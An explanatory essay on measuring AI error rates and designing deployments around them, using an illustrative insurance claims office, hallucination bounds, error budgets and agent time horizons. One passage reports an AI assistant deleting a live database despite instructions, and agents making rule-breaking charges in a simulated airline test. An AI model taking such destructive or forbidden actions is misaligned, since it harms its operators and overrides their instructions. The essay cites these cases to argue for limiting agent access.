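# Designing AI deployments around errors that cannot be eliminated

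## What is an error rate, and what does it leave out?

AI models now read insurance claims, summarize medical notes, search police photographs and drive taxis, and they make mistakes in all of these jobs. Better training and checking reduce the mistakes, but nothing eliminates them in open-ended use, partly because some inputs don't contain enough information to determine the right answer. An organization that deploys such a model therefore has to design the deployment to handle errors.

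An *error rate* is the share of cases in which a model's output is wrong by a stated standard. For an activity that doesn't divide into cases, it is the number of errors per hour or per mile of use. Suppose a model at an insurer's claims office reads 10,000 claims a day and decides whether to pay each one, and how much. It gets 2% of them wrong, or 200 a day. (All numbers about this office are illustrative.) Nobody could tell from the 2% alone whether the insurer should be pleased or should switch the model off.

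### Wrong by what standard, and out of how many?

An error rate depends on a written rule for what counts as wrong, and the choice of rule can change the rate a lot. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programs in the US, estimates each year how much of its spending was "improper." In CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025), the rate for traditional Medicare is 6.55%. According to CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026), an improper payment is one that doesn't meet the program's payment requirements. Insufficient paperwork is enough, and the rate is mostly not a count of fraud or carelessness. In a separate program of insurance subsidies, about 43% of the improper payments went to the right recipient in the right amount, but someone had broken a procedural rule in making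 them.

The standard can also be wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through a simulated airline service desk. Earlier researchers had found faults, such as incorrect answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of its 50 tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 sound tasks, the same models all scored significantly higher on accuracy.

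An error rate also depends on its denominator. The Medicare figure is a share of dollars, not of claims. If the claims office's 200 errors were all in its largest claims, 2% of claims could easily account for 20% of the money. Driving doesn't divide naturally into cases, so people count crashes per mile. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports 0.71 crashes with any injury per million driverless miles through March 2026, compared with 3.91 for its benchmark of human drivers in the same areas.

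Even a rate per mile depends on what counts as a crash. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reviewed 736 public-road crashes of automated cars and judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, counting only such crashes, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The researchers could not calculate a rate for the other companies, which must report their crashes but not mileage.

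### The true rate and the estimate

The claims office can't observe its true error rate, so it estimates the rate from a sample of claims that examiners recheck. If they recheck 1,000 claims and find 20 errors, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. The method used to calculate this interval captures the true rate in about 95 out of 100 samples. At 10,000 claims a day, the interval corresponds to 120 to 310 errors a day.

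Larger samples narrow the range. CMS reviewed 37,651 claims for its 2025 figure and got an interval of 5.9% to 7.2%. CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data* gives the 2024 rate as 7.66%, with an interval of 7.2% to 8.1%. The two intervals meet only at 7.2%, so the improvement is probably real. Wyoming's estimate of 18.5% is based on only 76 claims, and its interval runs from minus 7.0% to 44.1%. A share of payments can't be negative, so 76 claims are too few for the formula to give a sensible interval.

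An estimated error rate also depends on which questions it covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out statistical methods that separate accuracy on a test's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Buyers usually care about the wider population, where accuracy is harder to estimate precisely. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed test but not on the wider population, according to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work.

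Related cases make an estimated error rate less certain. A thousand claims from ten clinics give the office less information than a thousand claims from a thousand clinics, because claims from one clinic tend to go wrong for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using "clustered" standard errors, which treat each group of related questions, not each question, as the independent unit.

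### What the average hides

**Severity** comes first because it is the easiest to express in money. If each of the 200 daily errors costs \$5, the office loses \$1,000 a day and may reasonably accept that. At \$5,000 each, it loses \$1 million a day. Real errors usually vary in severity. If 190 errors cost \$5 each and 10 cost \$5,000 each, the office loses \$50,950, an average of about \$255 per error, although no individual error costs that amount.

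In medicine, too, error rates don't measure how serious the errors are. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covers summaries of 100 emergency visits written by two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models invented some facts and left out clinically relevant ones, but individual errors had, on average, a low potential for harm. Only one of the 30 studies of medical summarization in a review that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites analyzed the risk to patients. Rabanser and colleagues leave harm out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, averaging would hide the danger of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1%.

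Errors can also pile up on one group. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the face-search software behind a national police database. Some of its searches used a photograph of a person who was not in the database, so that any match above the similarity threshold was false. The results come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025):

| Similarity threshold | Right person found, when present | False match, everyone | False match, white subjects | False match, Black women |
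|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, almost nobody faces the overall false-match rate of 2.7%. The rate for Black women is uncertain (its standard error is 2.6 percentage points), but no plausible correction brings it near the 0.04% for white subjects. The claims office's errors could be just as unevenly distributed while its overall error rate stays at 2%. If 500 of its 10,000 daily claims come from one kind of claimant and all 200 errors fall on them, those people face an error rate of 40% and everyone else faces none.

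An error rate also leaves out when the errors happen. If every claim carries an independent 2% chance of error, the daily count has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so on about 19 days in 20 the office sees between 172 and 228 errors, which staff can plan for. A model could instead make no errors for 49 days and then get every claim wrong on the fiftieth because a software update swapped two fields on the form. The average over the 50 days is still 2%, but all 10,000 wrong decisions come from a single day.

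Averaging also hides whether a given case fails every time or only sometimes. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. Their results were more consistent on any one table problem than on any one logic problem, but varied more from one table problem to another. An insurer can identify a type of claim that always fails and stop giving it to the model. Intermittent failures are harder to isolate, and they seem to be common. Rabanser and colleagues gave each task to each model five times and found that models able to solve a task often failed it on another attempt.

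### Random variation and missing knowledge

Statisticians sort the uncertainty behind errors into two kinds. *Aleatory* uncertainty is random variation in the thing being predicted. *Epistemic* uncertainty is lack of knowledge. If the claims model makes errors on a rare type of policy because its training data held only three examples, the uncertainty is epistemic, and more examples should help.

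The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on what is known, though. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, the standard case of pure chance. Somebody who knows the coin's full physical state can predict the result better than chance, so uncertainty that had looked aleatory becomes epistemic. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) makes explicit that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource, such as more data or additional features.

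Collecting more data is the usual response to a model that errs, and it does not always help. If a fold in a scanned claim hides a digit of the amount, another 10,000 folded scans won't reveal it, but a phone call to the clinic will. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) contains a proof that such cases exist. In its constructed example, no quantity of data of the kind seen in deployment reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation obtained by a different route removes it completely. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the two categories, documents that researchers still disagree about how to define and measure epistemic uncertainty. Designers will probably find it more useful to ask what extra information would settle the case, and whether anyone can get it.

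### Confidence scores and calibration

A model that can't avoid errors might still be able to flag them. A *confidence score* is a number attached to an output, meant to rank outputs by how likely they are to be right. Rabanser and colleagues got their scores in the simplest way, by asking each model, after it finished a task, how confident it was.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Of 1,000 claims that the model scores at 90%, about 900 should turn out right; if only 800 do, the model is overconfident by ten points in that band. Expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average of these gaps across all bands, weighted by the number of cases in each. A faulty answer key inflates it, because a model that confidently gives the right answer but is marked wrong looks overconfident.

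Even perfectly calibrated scores may not help the office find errors. If the claims model gives every claim a score of 98% and is right 98% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but the scores don't distinguish the 200 wrong outputs from the rest. For that, the office needs *discrimination*, meaning that correct outputs tend to get higher scores than incorrect ones. Rabanser and colleagues measured it as the share of pairs, one success and one failure, in which the success had the higher score. Across models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on the service-desk tasks but not on GAIA, a test of open-ended research and file handling, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

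To turn scores into decisions, the office needs a *calibration set*, a group of labelled cases kept out of training and used to set a threshold. The office might draw 2,000 claims at random from a batch of 12,000, have senior examiners decide them, and find the score above which the model's errors are rare enough. It then applies that threshold to the other 10,000 claims.

Generalizing from the 2,000 claims to the 10,000 assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and new cases together would not change their joint distribution. The random draw guarantees this here, because every claim in the batch was equally likely to land in the calibration set. If the office had used only claims that customers had appealed, it would have tuned its threshold on unusually contentious cases.

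*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it is used on. For the face-search test, the laboratory photographed actors, extras and police cadets, and the pictures were generally good. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police typically search with images from security cameras, phones, dashcams, doorbells or social media. The laboratory notes that the range of similarity scores can change with image quality, so a threshold may need retuning. The results in the table above therefore describe performance on the laboratory's photographs, and we can only guess how well they apply to a blurred image from a doorbell camera.

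### Four decisions

The manager of the claims office has to decide how much error to allow and in what unit, since 200 errors, \$50,950 and a 40% rate for one group can all describe the same day. She has to choose which claims to withhold from the model, which depends on whether its scores can identify the ones it would get wrong. She has to say what evidence she would accept for the vendor's stated error rate, including how many claims it must cover and how recent they must be. She also has to decide who bears the loss from the remaining errors, because if she doesn't, it will often be the claimant.

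## Why can errors not be eliminated?

The claims office could probably get rid of many of its 200 daily errors by buying a better model, but other errors have causes that a better model doesn't remove. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes an error that a better model fixed. DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spelled the word out and got 1.

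### Four sources of error

Sometimes the input doesn't determine the answer. The *Bayes error* is the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve from the given inputs alone. For each input x, the best possible rule picks the most probable answer y and is wrong with probability 1 − max P(y | x). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all inputs. Suppose that on 100 of the office's claims each day, a smudge hides whether the patient stayed overnight, nothing else on the form reveals it, and 70% of these patients went home. The best rule assumes that they all went home and gets 30 claims a day wrong, so the office's error rate can't fall below 0.3%, however good the model is. As with the folded scan, a call to the clinic would lower that minimum.

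Some facts are definite but appear too rarely in training data for a model to learn them. For example, no pattern links people's names to their birthdays, so a model can only guess a birthday that is missing from that data.

Other tasks have no efficient solution. If a cipher is sound, even a superhuman model can't recover the message without the key in any practical amount of time.

Finally, a model may be used in conditions that were absent from its training data. If regulators introduce a new billing code in January, a model trained on claims up to December can only extrapolate from older codes.

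### From generating statements to judging them

The theory is most developed for rare facts. Kalai and colleagues study a *base model*, a language model trained to predict text from a large corpus, with no further training to make it helpful or truthful. They assume that the corpus contains no false statements, which favors the model.

Their proof compares generating a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any base model can serve as a judge. Take the probability that the model assigns to a statement, and call the statement valid if that probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible wrong statements. Then test the judge on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training distribution and half of it random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

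error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the total probability that the model puts on statements the judge accepts and the total that the training distribution puts on them.

The factor of 2 comes from the wrong statements that the judge accepts. Each makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/E, more than twice its share of the test. The judge also rejects some true statements. The model must put about as much total probability on the rejected statements as the training distribution does (the gap is δ). At most V/E of that probability can go to the true statements among them, so the rest must go to errors.

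A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know," so V/E is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the judge gets 15% of its test wrong and δ is one percentage point, the base model errs on at least 2 × 15 − 0.5 − 1 = 28.5% of such questions.

The bound guarantees errors only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of miscalibration, but it concerns how a model spreads probability over texts, not whether its confidence scores match how often it is right. They argue that standard pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise the model could improve its training score just by scaling some probabilities up or down. Later training can make δ large, which removes the guarantee.

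### Facts that appear once

The judge's error rate is hard to know in advance. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues replace it with the *singleton rate*, which a developer could find by counting. This is the share of training statements that answer a question the corpus answers only once.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species she has recorded only once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthday appears only once, roughly 20% of new questions will be about people whose birthday never appeared. A guess at any of those birthdays has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

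The formal result holds with probability of at least 99%. With s for the singleton rate, N for the number of training statements and E now for the number of wrong answers to each question, it is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million statements, 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, the bound is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient training method can reach about 20.1% under the same conditions, so the bound could not be much higher. With only 10,000 statements, though, the third term alone is 90 percentage points, which makes the bound useless.

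The theorem also assumes that each question has one right answer, that this answer is drawn at random and independently of the answers to other questions, and that it can be written in only one way. New questions must come from the same distribution as the training questions. Real data violate all of these assumptions to some degree. Kalai and colleagues point out that false statements in the corpus, or several ways of stating a fact, should raise the error rate. Patterns in the data should lower it, since a model can guess someone's nationality from their name much better than chance.

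*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, reports that follow-up experiments largely support the link between singletons and errors. It also discusses errors that singletons don't explain. For example, models have often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned in many places. The likely cause is the way a neural network stores titles, and an ordinary database would store them better.

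### Going beyond the training data

If the bound depends on δ being small, a developer might hope to escape it by making δ large. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this isn't enough under their assumptions. They define a model's *innovation rate* as the probability that it outputs a statement absent from its training data. Suppose that at most K statements are true and that U statements are absent from the training data. Then, with probability of at least 1 − η,

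error rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(ηU))

With a million true statements, a billion unseen ones and η = 1%, the bracketed term is 0.9. A model that says something new 10% of the time (its innovation rate) therefore has, with 99% probability, an error rate of at least 0.9 × 10% = 9%. This bound doesn't depend on calibration, and a bigger corpus doesn't help unless it lowers the innovation rate.

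The weak point is the assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This rules out learning from patterns. Even if the training data contained thousands of correct sums, an unseen 20 + 30 = 51 would be as likely to be true as an unseen 20 + 30 = 50. Das and Srivastava can loosen the assumption somewhat, but this weakens the bound. Their framework also leaves out prompts and treats everything in the corpus as true.

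Das and Srivastava tested how much the assumptions matter by training very simple models, which predict each word from the previous one to six words, on 2,350 customer reviews. Innovation and error rates stayed close together. But this is weak evidence about a frontier model, because an "error" here was a text that a judge didn't accept as a review, and such simple models barely generalize. They also suggest that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce errors while innovation continues.

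### Are wrong answers inevitable?

A model that can decline to answer doesn't have to give wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never errs because it answers only what it can with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), its summary of the research, therefore calls it a misconception that hallucinations (plausible false statements) are inevitable. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable.

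Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, criticizes an earlier impossibility proof on similar grounds. The proof relies on infinitely many inputs, but real inputs have a limited length, so a big enough training set could in theory contain them all. The proof also allows only one correct answer per input, although many sentences can express the same fact, and it counts "I don't know" as an error. The point about length is correct but of little practical help, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10^1477 different texts of 1,000 characters.

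Results about infinite sets also depend heavily on which set one picks. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies algorithms that see examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings in it. Earlier researchers had proved that if the candidate languages can be put in a numbered list, some algorithm eventually stops making errors. The paper shows that for collections too large to list, the lowest achievable error rate can be any positive rate. Neither result provides an error rate for a claims model.

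Xu thinks that errors are inevitable for a system that must cope with an open-ended world. Someone who tells a machine that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x expects it to work out 1 × 2. A system that answers only from memory can't do that, and a system that generalizes will sometimes make mistakes. Training a second model to catch the errors won't eliminate them, because the second model also has to generalize to unfamiliar cases.

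Both camps accept that a system can avoid wrong answers by leaving questions unanswered, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Xu objects that nobody would want a system that never answered.

### What declining costs

Kalai and colleagues measured the trade-off between answering more questions and making more errors in GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They gave it SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With no instructions about scoring, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. When they told it in the prompt that only correct answers earned credit, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and left 1.5% unanswered. Guessing more often raised the share of right answers by about 6 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by about 56.

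Declining looks worthwhile in that case, but it also loses some right answers. The same researchers had Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and decline if its answers were inconsistent. Wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of the questions, and right answers fell from 71% to 61%. This change would lower the model's score on the many benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know."

Suppose the claims model declined to decide 1,000 claims a day, including 150 of the 200 it would have gotten wrong. The office would still have 50 errors a day, and somebody else would have to decide the 1,000 claims, 850 of which the model would have handled correctly.

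### How often current models are wrong

Late-2026 models make this trade very differently. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test from October 2026, measures factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Models may decline to answer without penalty. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly.

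Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and its published results imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. A business that can look up the answers to questions the model declines would probably prefer Gemini, while one that can easily discard wrong answers might prefer Claude.

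The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, so it gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions it failed to get right, and to less than 4% of all questions.

Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, and the current version is harder because it drops questions that had become too easy. But a newer model doesn't always make fewer errors. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 got 67.2% right, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but also gave more wrong answers, and the two models' net scores were level. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports the same pattern when comparing it with Mythos 5.

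These figures do not predict the claims office's error rate. The questions are deliberately hard and test a model's recall, whereas a claims model is given the form to read.

### Outputs that a program can check

The strongest argument that errors can be eliminated comes from tasks where a program can check the output exactly. Finding the prime factors of a huge number may be impractical, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. Similarly, a *proof checker* is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from stated rules. If the checker itself works, it rejects every invalid proof a model produces, so users never receive one, though they may receive no proof at all.

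The remaining risk is checking the wrong thing. Suppose the office's rule is to pay 80% of a bill after subtracting a \$200 deductible, and a model writes the code. A proof checker could confirm that the code follows this formula for every possible bill. But if the policy applies the deductible only once a year and the formula omits this, the code will pay \$640 instead of \$800 on a customer's second \$1,000 bill of the year. It will underpay every such claim by \$160 even though the proof is valid.

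Looser checks let more errors through. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, accepts a software fix if it passes a set of tests, so it misses any fault the tests don't cover. For legal work, Artificial Analysis now compares each document with its sources and gives no credit to any that contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets every criterion on the grading list.

Much of the claims office's work has no exact check. A program can verify the arithmetic of a payment, but not whether a treatment was medically necessary. A proof about the formula also cannot show that the model read the bill correctly. If the model reads a smudged \$7,000 as \$1,000, the code will apply the formula correctly and still produce the wrong payment.

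## How much error can a deployment afford?

The manager of the claims office can start with what its errors cost. She lists the ways a decision can be wrong and estimates three numbers for each: how many such errors happen a day, how likely somebody is to correct one, and what it costs if nobody does. The chance of correction varies a lot. A claimant whose valid claim the model denies may appeal, while one who receives too much money will probably keep quiet. For each kind of error,

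expected loss per day = errors per day × (1 − chance of correction) × cost if uncorrected

With illustrative numbers, the office's 200 daily errors look like this:

| Kind of error | Errors a day | Chance of correction | Cost if uncorrected | Expected loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment slightly wrong | 150 | 20% | \$10 | \$1,200 |
| Valid claim denied | 40 | 30% | \$600 | \$16,800 |
| Large bill misread | 10 | 50% | \$4,400 | \$22,000 |
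| Total | 200 | | | \$40,000 |

Misread large bills are 5% of the errors but 55% of the loss, so the office should probably work on them first. They also make the total loss uncertain, because the office has few examples from which to estimate their cost. If an uncorrected misreading of a large bill really costs \$8,800, the total rises to \$62,000.

The costs have to include what claimants lose. An insurer that counted only its own money would record every wrongful denial as a gain.

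Rabanser and colleagues use similar arithmetic to score the safety of AI agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. They multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violation. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations at their simulated airline desk. But their severity scale would be too coarse for the claims office. They weight a high-severity violation four times as heavily as a low-severity one, whereas a misread large bill costs the office 440 times as much as a slightly wrong payment.

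### Good enough compared with what?

Whether \$40,000 a day is too much depends on the baseline, and the obvious baseline is the process that the model replaces. If the office's examiners got 1% of claims wrong, or 100 a day, a model that makes 200 errors a day is worse and one that makes 90 is better, provided that the office judges the examiners and the model by the same rule on the same kinds of claims.

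High benchmark scores don't settle this comparison. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

A human baseline also depends on which people are measured. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, times skilled contractors on its test tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because the contractors know less about the project. Using a human baseline also means accepting the old process's error rate, even if 100 wrong decisions a day was already a scandal.

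A fixed ceiling avoids that problem. The office sets a maximum error rate based on the consequences of error and applies it to people and models alike, as aviation regulators do with numerical targets for catastrophic failures. Anyone can check performance against the ceiling. But a very strict ceiling can exclude a model that would make fewer mistakes than the examiners, and a lax one gives the office no reason to improve after meeting it.

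British safety law requires risks to be kept "as low as reasonably practicable." Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of a further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose an extra check costs \$1,500 a day and prevents \$1,000 of losses. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the check, but this standard may well require it. The standard would not require a check that costs \$50,000 for the same benefit. No fixed ratio defines "grossly," so two honest assessors can disagree about whether an office complies.

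The manager can combine the three baselines. Suppose the model saves \$40,000 a day in examiners' time, but its present errors cancel the whole saving. She decides that errors may use up a tenth of it, or \$4,000 a day. The average error costs \$200, so her ceiling is **20 wrong decisions a day**, which is 0.2% of claims and a fifth as many errors as the examiners used to make. Below the ceiling, she still adopts any further check unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents.

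This is the office's error budget. It covers every wrong decision that leaves the office after all checks and reviews, including those that somebody later corrects. Limiting the number of errors limits their cost only while the mix of errors stays the same. Twenty misread large bills would cost \$44,000, so the manager also allows no more than one a day.

### Errors that need their own limit

Two errors can have the same expected loss even if only one of them could bankrupt the operator. An error that costs \$10 and happens 1,000 times a day has an expected loss of \$10,000 a day. So does an error that costs \$10 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each day. An insurer with \$5 million in reserves can treat the \$10 errors as a running cost, but a single \$10 million error would bankrupt it. The chance of that within a year is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%, so the insurer may not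 last long enough for its losses to average out.

No amount of money can undo some harms. Suppose a few of the office's 10,000 daily claims are requests to approve urgent treatment, and the model wrongly refuses about one a month. This adds only 0.03 errors a day to the table, but paying thousands of physiotherapy bills correctly doesn't make up for those refusals. The manager sets a separate limit for them and enforces it by letting the model approve urgent requests but requiring a person to make any refusal. Some risk remains because the model may not recognize that a request is urgent.

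Agents seem to need such limits. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that most of their failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues cite the software company Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An agent without the access needed to delete the database could not have made that error, whatever its average error rate.

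### Enforcing a budget

The term "error budget" comes from site reliability engineering, Google's approach to running large online services. A team sets a *service level objective*, for example that 99.9% of requests will succeed over four weeks. The other 0.1% is the error budget. If the service receives 10 million requests in that time, 10,000 may fail. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends a target, usually below 100%, above which almost all users should be happy with the service.

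The budget settles a conflict between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and the engineers running the service, who want fewer risky changes. An article from USENIX (2015), a computing association, explains that the two teams at Google agreed on a quarterly "unreliability budget" so that negotiating skill or office politics wouldn't decide the matter. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, releases go ahead as long as the service meets its target. If failures over the preceding four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes and releases except the most urgent fixes.

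Halting releases works because releases cause many of the failures. Google (2018) lists new software versions among its top sources of outages. The organization must also commit in advance to acting on the budget. Google warns that the target otherwise becomes just another reported metric.

The claims office can make the same kind of commitment in advance. Its error budget for four weeks is 560 wrong decisions out of 280,000, and the manager can agree with the model's vendor today on what will happen if the office exceeds it.

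Errors are harder for the office to count than for Google. A failed web request usually leaves an error code in a log, but a wrong decision about a claim looks like a right one, so the office has to estimate its errors from audits. If examiners recheck 200 random claims a day, they recheck 5,600 in four weeks. If the error rate exactly matches the budget, they should find about 11 errors, though the count would vary by chance and fall between 5 and 18 about 97% of the time. If they find 15, the manager can't tell whether the office has exceeded its error budget.

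Google's remedy of freezing the software may also fail. If a new billing code causes the model to make errors, a freeze won't stop them. The office needs a rule that takes work away from the model, such as sending all claims with the new code to examiners until the error rate is back within budget.

### Errors over many steps

So far the model has made one decision per claim. Suppose the office also has an agent reconcile a hospital's account in 100 steps, all of which must be right. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability

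0.99^100 ≈ 37%

To complete a 100-step task 99% of the time, an agent needs a success rate per step of 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99%. When the error allowed for the task is small, the error allowed per step is roughly that amount divided by the number of steps.

Agents can sometimes recover from mistakes. If this one detects and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and it completes about 90% of the tasks.

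The calculation also assumes that a step is no harder in a long task than in a short one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested this with chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the last result by one listed number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains of 24 steps eight times each, and did the same with 48-step versions that began with the same 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts (87%) when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued. For another open model, gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the shared steps by about 32 percentage points.

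The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have caused the largest part of the drop. These are small models and an artificial task, but the result suggests that a success rate measured on short tasks may be too optimistic for long ones. Splitting a task can help. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about that of the short version. An office that wanted to copy this would need a way to verify the intermediate result.

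### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so METR measures their length by the time a human expert needs. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of what happens at other lengths. Each minute of human work carries the same chance of failure (a constant *hazard*), however much of the task the agent has already done. Success then decays like a radioactive substance. If H is the 50% horizon, then

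chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/H)

length completed with probability p = H × ln p / ln 0.5

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length H, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about H/3, 99% of the time on tasks of about H/69 and 99.9% of the time on tasks of about H/693. An agent that does eight-hour tasks half the time would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes.

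Ord's constant-hazard model fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had estimated 15. The model fitted human results less well. People completed half of the tasks that took about an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts that they would complete 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

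In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis had let the hazard change with task length, and the estimated hazard fell for every AI model. The fitted curve has the form

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the scale and k the shape. A constant hazard means k = 1. The estimates for AI agents were around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. A lower k makes an agent better at very long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts, but worse at short ones. With k = 0.6, the length completed 99% of the time falls from 1/69 of the 50% horizon to about 1/1,160, which turns the seven minutes into 25 seconds.

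METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than this one and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain." This is a problem for anyone with an error budget, because error budgets usually concern the 99% end of the curve.

Zhao also points out that a curve fitted across many tasks can't show whether the hazard falls *within* a task. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks, and on the other half has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of work. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks and 62.5% of two-hour tasks. The hazard appears to drop from 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second, although it never changes within any task.

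METR's data contain such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the hazard falls during a task, an agent needs less supervision once it is well into the task. If tasks simply differ, the designer should instead withhold the types that always fail, as with claims. So far, the evidence for a mixture looks stronger. Zhao reanalyzed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. However, the method assumes that early steps are equally hard in short and long tasks, and the arithmetic experiment contradicts that assumption.

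### How reliable are current agents?

METR's published horizons have grown very quickly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a May 2026 METR report that put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. With a constant hazard, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of almost four hours. But the 50% horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours, and 5 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours, close to the reported 1.5. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that such intervals are wide because the best models have nearly exhausted METR's tasks.

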